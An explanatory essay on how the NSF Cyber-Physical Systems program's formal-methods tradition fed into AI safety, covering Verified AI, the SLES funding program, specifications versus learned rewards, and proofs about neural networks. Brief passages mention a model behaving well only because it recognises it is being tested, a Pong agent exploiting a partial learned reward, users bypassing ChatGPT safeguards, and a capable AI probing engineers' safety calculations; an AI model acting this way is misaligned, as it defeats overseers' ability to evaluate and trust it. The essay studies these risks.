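# The Influence of the NSF Cyber-Physical Systems Program's Formal-Methods Culture on AI Safety

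## The Cyber-Physical Systems program and its route into AI safety

A cyber-physical system (CPS) is a system in which computation senses and controls a physical process, such as a car with automatic braking, an aircraft under autopilot, a power grid or a surgical robot. Its behaviour depends on its software and physics together, so an engineer can understand each separately and still be wrong about how the system will behave. Helen Gill of the US National Science Foundation (NSF) coined the term in 2006, as Seshia recounts in *Explorations in Cyber-Physical Systems Education*. People from embedded computing, control theory, sensor networks and formal methods came together under the name. Formal methods are mathematical techniques for stating what a system must do and for proving or refuting that it does so.

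NSF set up its Cyber-Physical Systems program in 2008. The program spent about $856 million on 1,424 awards between 2009 and 2025, according to *Cyber-Physical System Foundations and Connected Communities (NSF CPS) Program* (Dubey, Sokolsky and Wachter, 2025). It matters to AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from doing harm, because part of the program's community brought with it a specific idea of what "safe" means. Under this idea, a system is safe when someone has specified what it must do and proved that it does so, with evidence that a certifier can check.

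### What NSF asked for

NSF's first CPS call for proposals, solicitation 08-611, *Cyber-Physical Systems (CPS)*, offered about $30 million for 30 to 40 projects. Gill was one of the call's two contacts. Part of NSF's reasoning was that certification had grown to more than half the total cost of complex systems, and that engineers verified these systems mainly by testing, which was becoming intractable. NSF attributed these problems to a gap between the mathematics of computer science, which is discrete, and that of engineering, which is mostly continuous. Without a theory to join the two, nobody could guarantee safety by design.

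NSF sorted the research it wanted into three themes: foundations; methods and tools; and components, run-time substrates and systems. Methods and tools included formal verification, new programming languages and optimisation tools. Under components, NSF wanted hardware and software that would be "certifiable at all levels". Formal methods were a prominent strand of the program, but not the only one. NSF also planned to build a new research community through a "virtual organization" and regular meetings of grant holders.

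### System, environment, specification

*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017) describes the usual formal verification procedure as having three inputs: a model S of the system, a model E of its environment, and a property φ that the system should have. The verifier determines whether S satisfies φ when running in E. If it does, some tools also supply a proof or certificate. If not, the tool typically returns a counterexample, a run of the system that violates φ.

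Suppose a car is approaching an obstacle and φ requires that the two never touch. At speed v, with brakes that give a constant deceleration b, the car needs a distance of v²/(2b) to stop. If E contains only stationary obstacles, a controller that always starts full braking before the gap shrinks to that distance satisfies φ, and the proof takes a few lines. If E also allows obstacles that roll towards the car, the verifier returns a counterexample in which the controller brakes as designed and the two still collide. S and φ are the same in both cases, so the proof holds only for the E it assumed.

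Practitioners often settle for less than a proof. No algorithm can decide in general whether a hybrid system, a model that mixes discrete switching with continuous motion, can reach a given state, even when the system is linear. Seshia and colleagues use "formal verification" for any technique that employs some part of the formal-methods apparatus, including simulations that search for violations of a formal specification. Industry already uses such simulations for automotive systems.

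Machine-learning alignment starts from the trained model. Developers of a large language model first train it to predict text, then adjust it using examples of good answers and human judgements about which of two answers is better. They commonly train a second network, called a reward model, to predict those judgements, and use reinforcement learning to make the language model give answers that score well. They then test the model on large sets of prompts, have people and other models try to provoke bad behaviour, and study its internal computations for signs of trouble. Developers have no specification φ that covers everything the model should do and no environment model E that limits what users may type. Their tests therefore mostly produce a failure rate on the cases that somebody tried, whereas formal verification aims to prove a statement about every run that E permits.

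### The texts

In 2014, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, interviewed André Platzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon who held an NSF early-career award. Platzer had developed KeYmaera, a tool for verifying cyber-physical systems. The interview, *André Platzer on Verifying Cyber-Physical Systems*, is an early sign of contact between research on these systems and AI safety.

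The same work reached a far larger audience through *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016). AI Magazine first published the article in 2015, and a draft of it was the basis for an open letter that collected more than 8,000 signatures. Russell and colleagues call the theory of cyber-physical systems and the verification of hybrid systems "highly relevant", and they cite a book by Platzer and a paper by Rajeev Alur of the University of Pennsylvania. They add that this work faces the same difficulties as the rest of verification: designers know an AI system's environment only in part, and learning makes the proofs harder. They also give the general form of a verification theorem, which is that if the environment meets certain assumptions, then the behaviour meets certain requirements. A verified agent can still do harm if the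 assumptions are false or the requirements are mistaken.

However, the agenda drew on CPS work in only one sentence and a few references, while covering topics from labour economics to autonomous weapons. Russell and colleagues illustrated advances in formal software verification with examples from outside the CPS program, namely seL4, an operating-system kernel with a machine-checked proof, and HACMS, a program of the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). For the long term, they doubted that anyone could write down human preferences across broad domains, and they also proposed research on systems that learn values, for instance by watching what people do.

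Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry deliberately brought the CPS view to AI safety. They wrote the first version of their paper in July 2016, in response to a call from a Carnegie Mellon workshop on safety and control for AI. They cite the open letter and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an agenda that machine-learning researchers had published a month earlier, and present their perspective as a complement to that agenda. They define Verified AI as the goal of AI systems with "strong, ideally provable, assurances of correctness" against mathematical requirements. Formal verification needs S, E and φ in a form that a tool can process efficiently. They derive five challenges from that need and propose a way to address each.

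1. Modelling the environment. For a self-driving car in rush-hour traffic, it may be impossible even to list the variables that matter. A deliberately loose model of E permits so much behaviour that the verifier reports mostly spurious bugs. They propose that designers extract the assumptions on which the proof depends, and that the system monitor those assumptions while it runs.
2. Writing the specification. Nobody has a formula for telling humans from other objects in a camera image. They would specify the whole vehicle instead, for example by a minimum distance from any object, and leave the image recogniser without an exact specification of its own.
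3. Modelling a system that learns. A circuit or a C program is a known object, whereas a neural network is large, hard to abstract and liable to change as new data arrives. Here they look to simplified models of the network that carry its uncertainty along, and to learners that explain their predictions.
4. Computational engines. Verification of hardware took off because solvers became fast. AI needs comparable engines, both to generate realistic test and training data and to handle requirements that take a numerical value where older ones were true or false. Their candidates are randomised and quantitative versions of formal methods.
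5. Correct-by-construction design. Ideally, designers would build verification into the making of the system. One route is to pair a learner with a checker that keeps returning counterexamples until the learned component meets its specification.

On the last of these, they concede that correctness by construction will probably be "difficult, if not impossible" for many systems, including autonomous cars, and they recommend a fallback at run time. Their example is Simplex, which pairs a complex, error-prone module with a simpler, verified backup. So by 2017, formal-methods researchers were already offering something weaker than a proof about the learned component itself. Nearly all the worked examples are about driving, where a safe distance is easy to state.

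### People and grants

In the October 2017 version of the paper, Seshia and colleagues acknowledge four NSF grants. One of them, CNS-1545126, is the CPS award for VeHICaL (Verified Human Interfaces, Control, and Learning for Semi-Autonomous Systems). CPS-VO's *VeHICaL* (2018), a project page on the CPS community's virtual organization site, lists Seshia as the project's leader from September 2016 to August 2021. His co-investigators at Berkeley were Sastry, Claire Tomlin, Ruzena Bajcsy and Tom Griffiths. They aimed to design the controller of a car or drone together with its human interface, and to prove guarantees about the combined system with a person in the loop.

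VeHICaL began two months after the first version of the Verified AI paper appeared, so the grant supported the idea's development but cannot have prompted it. The paper's acknowledgments also include TerraSwarm, a research centre whose sponsors included DARPA.

VeHICaL also supported work on machine-learning alignment. *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) fitted a reward function to people's choices between pairs of trajectories. CPS-VO lists the paper among VeHICaL's publications and tags it with the project's grant number. The three people who wrote the Verified AI paper wrote this one with Anca Dragan, so the same small group was working on provable requirements and learned preferences at the same time, with support from the same CPS project.

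AI safety money also went to CPS researchers. The Future of Life Institute, whose president is Max Tegmark, recommended $200,000 for Platzer's project on faster verification of AI-based cyber-physical systems. Kumar (2016) reports in *AI Researcher Andre Platzer* that the grant supported the first public release of the source code of KeYmaera X, the version of his tool then in development. The institute recommended a further $250,000 for Sadigh, by then at Stanford, for a project titled *Safe Learning and Verification of Human-AI Systems*. These grants are stronger evidence of influence than their size suggests, because an organisation devoted to AI safety chose to fund CPS methods. Seshia, Russell and Tegmark were later among the co-authors of the 2024 paper that named guaranteed safe AI.

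### Safe Learning-Enabled Systems

The two fields came closest in a joint funding program. In February 2023, NSF posted *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, a $20 million solicitation in partnership with the philanthropic funders Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant to NSF for the program, under its focus area of potential risks from advanced AI. *$20 million in NSF grants for safety research*, a post announcing the call on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, mentions "a year of negotiation" and calls Open Philanthropy's support essential. By that account, a good part of the push came from the AI safety side.

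NSF wrote the solicitation, known as SLES, in the vocabulary of both machine learning and formal methods. It drew on machine learning for techniques such as interpreting a model's "internal logic" and detecting anomalies, and for problems such as unjustified confidence on unfamiliar data and systems that end up "competently achieving unintended objectives". It drew on formal methods in requiring anyone who claimed to satisfy a safety specification to provide rigorous evidence. NSF accepted either mathematical proof or analysis with empirical support, and conceded that verifying a learned component for all possible inputs "may be difficult, if not impossible".

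The instructions to applicants are closer still to formal methods. Every proposal had to describe the system's components, state precisely what end-to-end safety meant for it, identify the environmental assumptions under which the safety properties held, and supply techniques for establishing how far they held. These four requirements correspond to S, φ, E and the verifier. NSF returned without review any proposal that lacked the required sections. David Corman, one of the program's four officers, had a background in the CPS program. Grantome, a grant-data site, lists him as the officer for a $1.1 million Berkeley grant on transportation CPS that began in 2012.

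In the first round, NSF gave $10.9 million to 11 projects. Two deal with generative AI. One, at Harvard, is on theoretical assurances for systems like ChatGPT, and the other, at UCLA and the University of Illinois, is on enforcing safety constraints in AI that generates sequences. A project at Wisconsin addresses data unlike any used in training. Most of the others concern robots, vehicles, power systems or control. Researchers at Illinois and South Carolina proposed a "Data-enabled Simplex", an update of the backup design that the Verified AI paper had recommended.

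Alur, whose paper Russell and colleagues had cited a decade earlier, brought the grant holders together at the University of Pennsylvania on 26 February 2025. *Science of Safe AI* (Alur, Păsăreanu and colleagues, 2025) reports that most SLES investigators "have their roots in control theory, cyber-physical systems, or formal methods". The organisers saw this as a gap, so they also invited specialists in machine-learning theory and natural language processing. The roughly eighty listed participants were nearly all academics or NSF staff, and they included Tomlin and Bajcsy from VeHICaL but nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind.

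The participants could not agree on a concise definition of safety. Some meant limits on the system's state, such as a drone that never hits the ceiling. Others meant resilience against attackers, or something closer to whether people can understand and trust the system. They did agree that safety depends on context. Alur and colleagues trace the program's origin to autonomous systems for control and robotics, where the need for safe operation is most evident, and regard safety as less well defined for users of chatbots. The group had its roots in written specifications, but it had no agreed specification of safety for chatbots, the most widely used kind of AI.

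NSF ran two rounds of SLES and now marks its page for *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* as archived. In 2025 it merged the CPS program with Smart and Connected Communities, a program for technology that serves local needs, under solicitation NSF 25-543. NSF's *Cyber-Physical System Foundations and Connected Communities (CPS)* still lists safe learning and formal methods for systems that integrate AI among its interests. Projects have become smaller. Dubey and colleagues give a ceiling of $1 million over up to four years, whereas a large project under the first solicitation could receive that much each year for five years. They also advise applicants to show reviewers that the research is more than "a design of a new AI model". The program was still on NSF's *Future Computing Research* list in May 2026, but CPS-VO's *Important 2026 CPS PI Meeting Information!* (2026) announced that smaller events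 would replace that year's investigators' meeting.

### Rival sources of the same ideas

The S, E, φ question predates the CPS program. Computer scientists were publishing on model checking, an automatic way of answering it, in 1981, and Lui Sha described Simplex in 2001, five years before Gill coined the term "cyber-physical systems". DARPA funded parallel work while the CPS program was running. Under HACMS, researchers used formal methods from the start to build high-assurance software for military vehicles. A later DARPA program, Assured Autonomy, addressed cyber-physical systems with learned components, nearly the same subject as SLES. Aviation has its own, older practice, in which a regulator requires evidence before an aircraft may fly. Platzer's showcase example for KeYmaera was ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft.

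Because the influence could have come from so many sources, each kind of evidence supports a limited conclusion. Russell and colleagues cite the CPS literature, which shows that they knew it and thought it relevant. A funding acknowledgement identifies who paid for a piece of work, and the Verified AI paper acknowledges both NSF and a DARPA-sponsored centre. Careers are harder to interpret, since someone like Seshia could have learned to ask for a specification from formal methods alone, even if the CPS program had never existed. SLES is the strongest evidence, because an AI safety funder helped to pay for the research and people from this community won most of the grants. Even so, Alur and colleagues trace the investigators' roots to three overlapping fields, and a researcher could come from control theory or formal methods without ever having held a CPS grant.

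## Specifications and learned preferences

A formal specification states mathematically what a system must do. CPS researchers often write specifications in a temporal logic, a language for requirements about time, such as that a condition holds at every moment, at some moment, or until something else happens. Machine-learning alignment mostly relies on reward models instead. Both methods score a system's behavior with a number, but the two scores mean different things.

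### A braking car in temporal logic

Take a car with automatic emergency braking, and require that it always stay at least 5 metres from whatever is ahead. Signal temporal logic, which Oded Maler and Dejan Nickovic introduced in 2004, before the CPS program existed, handles quantities that vary continuously over time. In it the requirement is:

G[0,T] (gap(t) ≥ 5)

G means "at all times", and [0,T] is the time interval the requirement covers. The formula is either true or false for any given run. It also has a margin, called robustness, which is the smallest gap during the run minus 5.

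Suppose a simulator records the gap once a second. In one run the gaps are 30, 18, 9, 6 and 7 metres. The smallest is 6, so the margin is +1 metre and the car met the requirement. In another run the gaps are 30, 16, 7, 4 and 5 metres. The smallest is 4, so the margin is −1 metre and the car broke the requirement. The gap's recovery to 5 metres doesn't change the result, because "always" allows no exceptions. In longer formulas, "and" takes the smaller of two margins, and "not" reverses the sign.

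The margin can guide a search for failures because, unlike a plain "true", it shows how close the car came to failing. Since the first run has a margin of +1, a program can raise the starting speed slightly, run the simulation again and see whether the margin falls. *Verified Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (Seshia, 2021) describes this as treating verification as optimisation. The program looks for the run with the lowest margin, and if that margin is below zero, it has found a bug.

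### A reward learned from comparisons

Now suppose nobody has written down the 5-metre rule. Instead, a person watches videos of the two runs and picks the better one. After many such choices, a learning algorithm fits a reward function R, which gives each run a score that accounts for the choices as well as possible. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952:

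P(person picks A over B) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)))

If A has a reward of 2 and B a reward of 1, the model predicts that the person will pick A with probability e²/(e² + e), or about 73%.

A reward model that scores one run 102 and another 101 predicts that people will prefer the first 73% of the time, as it would for any two scores one point apart. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) rescales its learned rewards to an average of zero, because the comparisons don't determine where zero lies. So a learned reward has no natural line between acceptable and unacceptable behavior. A margin of −1 on a formal specification means that the car broke the rule, whereas a reward of −1 means only that people would tend to prefer a run with a higher reward. But the reward can reflect things that nobody thought to list, such as how smoothly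 the car braked.

AI companies also publish ordinary-language specifications of how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec. Unlike a learned reward, these documents state requirements. But a verifier cannot use them as the formal specification φ, because someone still has to judge whether a given answer complies, and two careful readers may disagree.

### The argument for formal specification

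The case for writing requirements in mathematics rests on three premises.

1. Someone other than the designer must be able to check that a system is safe.
2. Nobody can check a requirement that nobody has stated exactly.
3. People can state exactly the properties that matter for safety.

If all three premises hold, a safe system needs a formal specification. Alignment researchers also accept the need for checking, since they test their models. Whether checking needs an exact statement depends on the kind of check. A proof about every possible run certainly needs one, but people can judge many things they cannot define. Christiano and colleagues designed their method for tasks where a person can recognise the desired behaviour without being able to demonstrate it, such as making a simulated robot do a backflip. A viewer can watch a hundred attempts and count the successes without a formula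 for a backflip, which gives evidence about those attempts only.

Most of the dispute is about whether the properties that matter can be stated mathematically, and the answer depends on the property.

"Keep your distance" can be written in one line, as above, but getting that line right takes more work. A car that must always keep 5 metres away can never park or join a queue, so the designers have to add conditions, for example on speed. These conditions still use only quantities that an instrument can measure.

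Nobody has a formula for recognising a pedestrian. A colour image of 1000 by 600 pixels consists of 1.8 million numbers, each from 0 to 255, and an exact specification would have to pick out the combinations that show a person. Labelling a set of photographs gives the right answer only for the photographs in that set.

Whether a model has followed the rule "Do not deceive the user" depends on what the model treats as true, what the user believes, and whether the model answered in order to create a false belief. None of these appears in a transcript. Engineers can write narrower rules, such as never reporting that a software test passed unless the log shows a pass, but a model could obey that rule and still mislead by leaving something out. Seshia and colleagues acknowledge that a task may be impossible to specify if it involves "a version of the Turing test", and open conversation closely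 resembles that test.

### Specifying the whole car

The CPS community has a good answer to the pedestrian problem in the Verified AI paper's proposal to specify the whole vehicle instead of the recogniser. If the recogniser misses a pedestrian but the car still stops in time, the miss did no harm. If the car does not stop, the distance between the car and the pedestrian shows the violation. Seshia and colleagues think an approximate specification, inferred by software from observed behaviour, could be enough for testing the recogniser itself.

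Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia (2017) applied this idea in *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*. The VeHICaL grant and two DARPA programs helped fund the study. Falsification means searching for a run that violates a specification. The first test system was a simulated car that uses radar to detect obstacles within 30 metres and a camera with a neural network to detect those farther away. The specification required only that the car avoid a collision by keeping its distance from the obstacle above zero. The car could start at up to 40 miles per hour and up to 60 metres from a stationary vehicle, and the camera could in principle receive any image.

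There are too many possible images to search them all, so the researchers first simulated the car without the real network. They ran the simulation once with an imaginary classifier that is always right and once with one that is always wrong. Some starting conditions were safe in both cases, and some led to a crash in both. The network's mistakes matter only in the remaining conditions, where the car is safe only if the classifier is right. The researchers then tested the real network only in those conditions, using artificial pictures of a car on a desert road and varying the car's position across the road, its distance and the brightness.

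AlexNet, a well-known image classifier, tended to miss cars in the middle of the road, between the two lanes. With a dim picture of a car in that position, starting at 27 miles per hour from 45 metres away gave a margin of −23.86, which meant a collision. With the car moved to one side, where AlexNet recognised it, the same start gave a margin of +9.09. Other mistakes were harmless. A second network, Inception-v3, failed to detect a car 4.88 metres away, but the system does not depend on the camera at that range.

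They also trained their own network to detect cows on the road in a driving simulator. It classified 95% of its validation images correctly. When they tested the braking system with images the network had misclassified, the car hit the cow in most runs. The whole-system specification shows which errors lead to a crash, which an accuracy figure alone does not.

The method finds bugs but does not show that none remain, and Dreossi and colleagues do not expect to prove systems of this kind correct. They linked the starting distance to the picture by hand, and their three kinds of variation on one stretch of road cover very little of what a car's camera would record. Some evidence suggests that the approach carries over to real cars. Seshia reports 1,294 simulations of a self-driving car turning right while a pedestrian crosses, and the car broke the safety requirement in 2% of them. The team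 repeated seven of the cases on a test track. Cases that were safe in simulation were safe on the track 93.5% of the time, and unsafe ones were unsafe 62.5% of the time. The failures occurred because the car's software lost track of the pedestrian, which the team found without having to define "pedestrian".

The reply works because a collision is a physical event outside the learned component. Some of what language models do also happens outside the model. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review of 38 studies, defines safety for agents, which are language models that take actions through software tools, as a temporal-logic formula over those actions. One of its examples is that authentication must come before access to data, which anyone can check against a log. The harm in deception, however, is a false belief in the user's mind. The whole system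 would therefore have to include the user, whose beliefs are even harder to specify than the model's output.

### Two preference papers from 2017

In the Berkeley paper that VeHICaL supported, Sadigh and colleagues asked people to choose between pairs of trajectories because people often cannot demonstrate the behaviour they want, such as an aggressive driving manoeuvre, or give it a numerical score.

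*APReL* (2021), a paper on a software library for such methods, describes the reward in that work as a linear function of trajectory features, which designers choose, with unknown weights. Someone who prefers trajectory A to B is in effect saying that the weighted features of A add up to more than those of B, and this answer divides the space of possible weights with a plane. Because people make mistakes, the algorithm treats the weights on the wrong side as less likely instead of discarding them. It then constructs a new pair of trajectories whose comparison should eliminate as much of the remaining space as possible. Sadigh and colleagues proved a bound on how many rounds the method needs to converge. In simulated driving, it found the intended reward faster than methods that did not actively choose their questions or did not construct the trajectories themselves. They also ran a user study.

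Christiano and colleagues, at OpenAI and DeepMind, replaced the hand-chosen features with a neural network that learned to predict rewards from people's comparisons of clips one to two seconds long. On simulated robot tasks, 700 comparisons brought the system close to what ordinary reinforcement learning achieved with the true reward. The backflip took 900 comparisons and less than an hour of a person's time. Atari games were harder. With 5,500 comparisons, the system learned a good deal on most of them but never got past the first level of Q*bert.

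Christiano and colleagues also found a failure that CPS researchers would recognise as a specification problem. When they gathered comparisons only at the start of training, the agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and it repeated the same volley endlessly. The agent was optimising a learned reward that captured only part of the goal. Collecting comparisons throughout training helped, but no theorem gives the number needed. Sadigh and colleagues at Berkeley could prove convergence because they assumed that a few known features describe what people want. Christiano and colleagues gave up that assumption, and with it the convergence proof, to reach tasks where nobody knows the features.

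The evidence does not support reading either paper as the source of the other. They appeared within about a month of each other, in June and July 2017. Christiano and colleagues do not cite the Berkeley paper, and trace their basic approach to work from 2012 and 2014 by other groups. Sadigh and colleagues present theirs as building on research into label ranking. The papers have a looser connection through Berkeley, because Christiano and colleagues describe their method as a possible instance of a 2016 framework whose four creators included Dragan and Russell. The Berkeley paper had some influence on later research into reward design. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) names it as the most similar earlier work.

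Formal methods are more visible in Sadigh's next work on learned rewards. Her thesis, *Safe and Interactive Autonomy* (2017), supervised by Seshia and Sastry, considers a self-driving car that predicts another driver's actions from a learned model of that driver's reward. The model will be somewhat wrong, so she assumes that its error is always below a bound δ. The model could overrate the action it scores highest by almost δ and underrate another by almost δ, so the driver might choose any action scored within 2δ of the highest. A falsifier can search those actions for one that causes a collision. In simulation, the car's plan for changing lanes became unsafe at δ = 0.11, and its plan for crossing an intersection became unsafe at only 0.025. From a person's answers to 100 comparisons, she settled on δ = 0.1, with a modest level of confidence. By that estimate, the lane change passes and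 the intersection fails. The learned reward here is part of the environment model E, while φ remains a written requirement not to crash.

### An objection from within formal methods

Mike Dodds of the formal-methods company Galois argues in *Specifications Don't Exist* (2025) that most ordinary software, like the AI systems discussed so far, has no specification. He contrasts a compiler with a web browser. Researchers have already built a formally verified compiler, so verifying GCC, a much larger one, would be enormously expensive but possible. Nobody could begin to verify a browser, because nobody can define mathematically what a browser is. Dodds claims that for most systems, there is reason to think no precise and coherent specification can be written.

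According to Dodds, the most useful specifications tend to be mathematically clean and easy to reason about. They also tend to describe what happens at a clear boundary, have the agreement of designers and users, and change little when the system does. Compilers, cryptographic libraries and small operating-system kernels, the well-known successes of verification, fit this description. He calls such systems a "tiny and very unrepresentative niche". The braking rule has most of these traits. A chatbot has a clear boundary, where text goes in and comes out, but designers and users do not agree on what the output should be.

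The objection is a practitioner's generalisation, and it applies most strongly to complete specifications. One of Dodds's own examples suggests a more modest alternative, the partial specification. The compiler for the Rust programming language can guarantee that a program written in its safe subset will not cause memory errors, whatever else the program does. Similarly, a minimum gap leaves out nearly everything about good driving but still rules out the worst outcome. AI safety could use such partial specifications, provided that somebody can state the worst outcomes.

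### Specifications written by language models

When a specification is possible but laborious to write, a language model might write it. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) treats the effort of writing specifications as the basic constraint on using formal verification in practice. *Intent Formalization* (2026) reports an early result in which language models wrote postconditions, which state what must be true when a function finishes. These postconditions caught one in eight real bugs in a collection from large Java projects. GPT-4 did substantially better than GPT-3.5, so accuracy seems to rise as models improve.

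Dantas and colleagues regard specification as the bottleneck for safe agents. They cite a benchmark on which only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations from ordinary language into a formal planning language had the right meaning. However, they give seven of their nine main findings the lowest grade of certainty and expect further studies to change the figures.

Measuring a translation's accuracy requires a correct answer to compare it with. *LTLGuard* (2026) counts a translation as correct if it is logically equivalent to an expected formula. For *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026), researchers first translated all 15 test requirements by hand. An engineer who uses a model because nobody has written the formula has no such answer to check against.

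In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether a verifier would catch a bad specification. They assembled 1,403 C programs that people had written for programming contests, 903 of them wrong. They gave GPT-5.5 and two other models a program and its problem statement, without revealing whether the program was correct, and asked for a formal specification. A verifier then checked the program against the specification. If the program was wrong, a faithful specification should make the check fail.

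Suppose a program should return the largest number in a list but returns the first. A specification that requires only some number from the list is too weak to catch the bug, and one that requires the first number repeats it, so the program passes either one. Wang and colleagues found both kinds of error. More elaborate prompting, in which the model worked out the requirement before seeing the code, did not eliminate them entirely. HoarePrompt, which analyzes code in ordinary language without producing a formal proof, was better at judging whether programs met their requirements. Contest problems also state their requirements unusually precisely, while an instruction such as "Do not deceive the user" provides far less detail to translate into a specification.

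## Mathematical guarantees for AI systems

A guarantee is a proof that a system meets its specification if its world model (another name for the environment model E) is accurate. As in the braking example, a valid proof gives no protection against anything the model leaves out, and better proof techniques cannot change that.

Formal-methods researchers have also lowered their aims for AI. In 2016, Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry wanted Verified AI to be "provably correct". In the 2020 version of their paper, they asked only for "strong, ideally provable, assurances", which allows for evidence short of a proof.

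### Worst-case and probabilistic guarantees

A worst-case guarantee covers every run that the world model permits. A probabilistic guarantee limits how often things go wrong:

Worst case: every run that E permits satisfies φ

Probabilistic: P(a run drawn from E violates φ) ≤ ε

For the second kind, E has to list what can happen and also give the probability of each situation. Assigning probabilities is reasonable for component wear or weather, but less so for people trying to cause a failure. If a chatbot gives a dangerous answer to one prompt in a million, an attacker will look for that prompt and share it.

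Testing can also support a probabilistic claim. For example, in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) infer that if a self-driving car covers a million miles without a test driver having to intervene, its failure rate is probably below one per million miles. The inference is fairly weak, since a car with exactly that failure rate would complete a million miles without a failure about 37% of the time. Reaching the usual 95% confidence would take about three million miles without a failure. The result also applies only to similar driving conditions, which may change if other drivers become more aggressive around self-driving cars as they get used to them.

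Engineers can get a stronger bound by reasoning about a system's parts. If two sensors each miss an obstacle one time in a thousand, and their failures are independent, both will miss it one time in a million. The calculation doesn't hold if a single cause can make both sensors fail, as when thick fog blinds a camera and a laser sensor together.

### Proofs about neural networks

The best-known early proofs about a neural network concern ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft in the same family as the ACAS X system that Platzer studied. In 2017, Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and colleagues published Reluplex, a tool for checking the 45 networks in a prototype of the system. Each network had 300 units across six hidden layers. It took five measurements, such as the distance and speed of the other aircraft, and output one of five pieces of advice, from "clear of conflict" to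 a strong turn left or right.

Each unit in these networks is a ReLU, which outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Suppose a tiny network computes y = max(0, x) + max(0, −x), and the task is to prove that y never exceeds 1 when x is between −1 and 1. If x is positive, only the first unit is active and y = x, and if x is negative, only the second is active and y = −x. Both cases are linear, and y is at most 1 in each. But with 300 units, there can be up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of active and inactive units, far too many to check one at a time. Reluplex works on the linear part of the problem first and splits a unit into its two cases only when it has to. Katz and colleagues also proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so nobody knows an algorithm that is fast on every network.

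"Reluplex: An Efficient SMT Solver for Verifying Deep Neural Networks" reports proofs about 42 of the neural networks built for the aircraft collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu. If another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, within set ranges of distance and speed, these networks will not advise "clear of conflict". The paper also reports an input that violates another requirement, and some checks that ran out of time. The proofs are worst-case guarantees because they cover every combination of inputs in the stated ranges, but they apply only to the networks' advice. Proving that two aircraft stay apart would also require a model of how they fly and how pilots or autopilots respond.

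Verifiers have since become much faster. By 2022, the benchmarks in the annual neural-network verification competition included VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million parameters. Verifiers had to prove only that its label for a given picture stays the same when the pixels change slightly. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, had 175 billion parameters, over a thousand times as many. Even with a fast enough verifier, researchers would need to specify a property worth proving about a language model, and small changes to a given input are only a small part of what can go wrong in a conversation.

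### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues proposed proving properties of the whole system and its effects on the world. They defined "guaranteed safe AI" as a family of approaches with three components: a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. These are the E, φ and verification procedure of the CPS tradition. The link is direct, since they list Seshia's work on Verified AI as a central example of the family. Besides Seshia, Russell and Tegmark, the paper's seventeen authors include Barrett, the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, and Jeannette Wing, who headed NSF's computing directorate when it launched the CPS program.

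"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" accepts three kinds of guarantee. The strongest is a proof that the system meets the specification for all inputs. The second is a sound upper bound on the probability of a violation. The weakest is an estimate of such a bound that converges as the verifier uses more computation, but could still be wrong when someone has to make a decision. The paper also proposes that the specification express how much risk society accepts, ideally after collective deliberation.

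Dalrymple and colleagues argue against relying on tests because testers can miss serious failures. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. A model might also behave well only because it can tell that it is being tested. Dalrymple and colleagues compare AI to bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory later brought the rate below 0.4% per decade. Unlike a bridge, however, a capable AI system might look for weaknesses in the engineer's calculations.

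Their positive argument rests on three premises.

1. The world model covers every route to harm that matters.
2. A verifier can handle a capable system.
3. Developers will adopt the result.

**The world model.** Dalrymple and colleagues include the first premise in their definition, which requires the world model to cover all potential future effects relevant to the specification. Andrew Dickson objects in *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety* (2024) that proofs are about symbols, not the physical world, and that the threats people worry about most are too complex to model. Proving that a DNA sequence is harmless, for example, would require a model of what it does in a human body.

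One reply is that the model can be incomplete if it errs on the side of caution. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend over-approximation where feasible, meaning the model allows for more than can really happen. A traffic model does not need to predict a pedestrian's path if it allows for every path the pedestrian could take at running speed. The system can also compare its observations with the model as it operates and switch to a safe mode if they disagree.

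This works well when physics sets tight limits, as it does for a pedestrian's speed. For the DNA sequence, nobody knows what limits to put in the model. If the model allows for every effect that biologists cannot exclude, the verifier will reject almost every sequence, including useful ones. So the premise is plausible for a power grid or a vehicle, but nobody has shown that it holds for a general-purpose assistant, which can affect the world through anything its users do with its answers.

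Suppose an AI system writes programs and a gatekeeper must decide from the code whether each one may run. In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) proved that no gatekeeper can approve every safe program and reject every unsafe one if each decision needs evidence that a machine can check in finite time.

The proof uses programs of the form "solve this puzzle, then open the safe", where opening the safe is the forbidden action. Such a program is safe exactly when its puzzle has no solution. If the gatekeeper could certify every safe program, it could recognise every computation that never ends, which Alan Turing's work on the halting problem shows is impossible. In one of Pérez-Acle's examples, a program searches for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes and opens the safe if it finds one. It passes a million-step test, but certifying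 it as safe would amount to proving Goldbach's conjecture.

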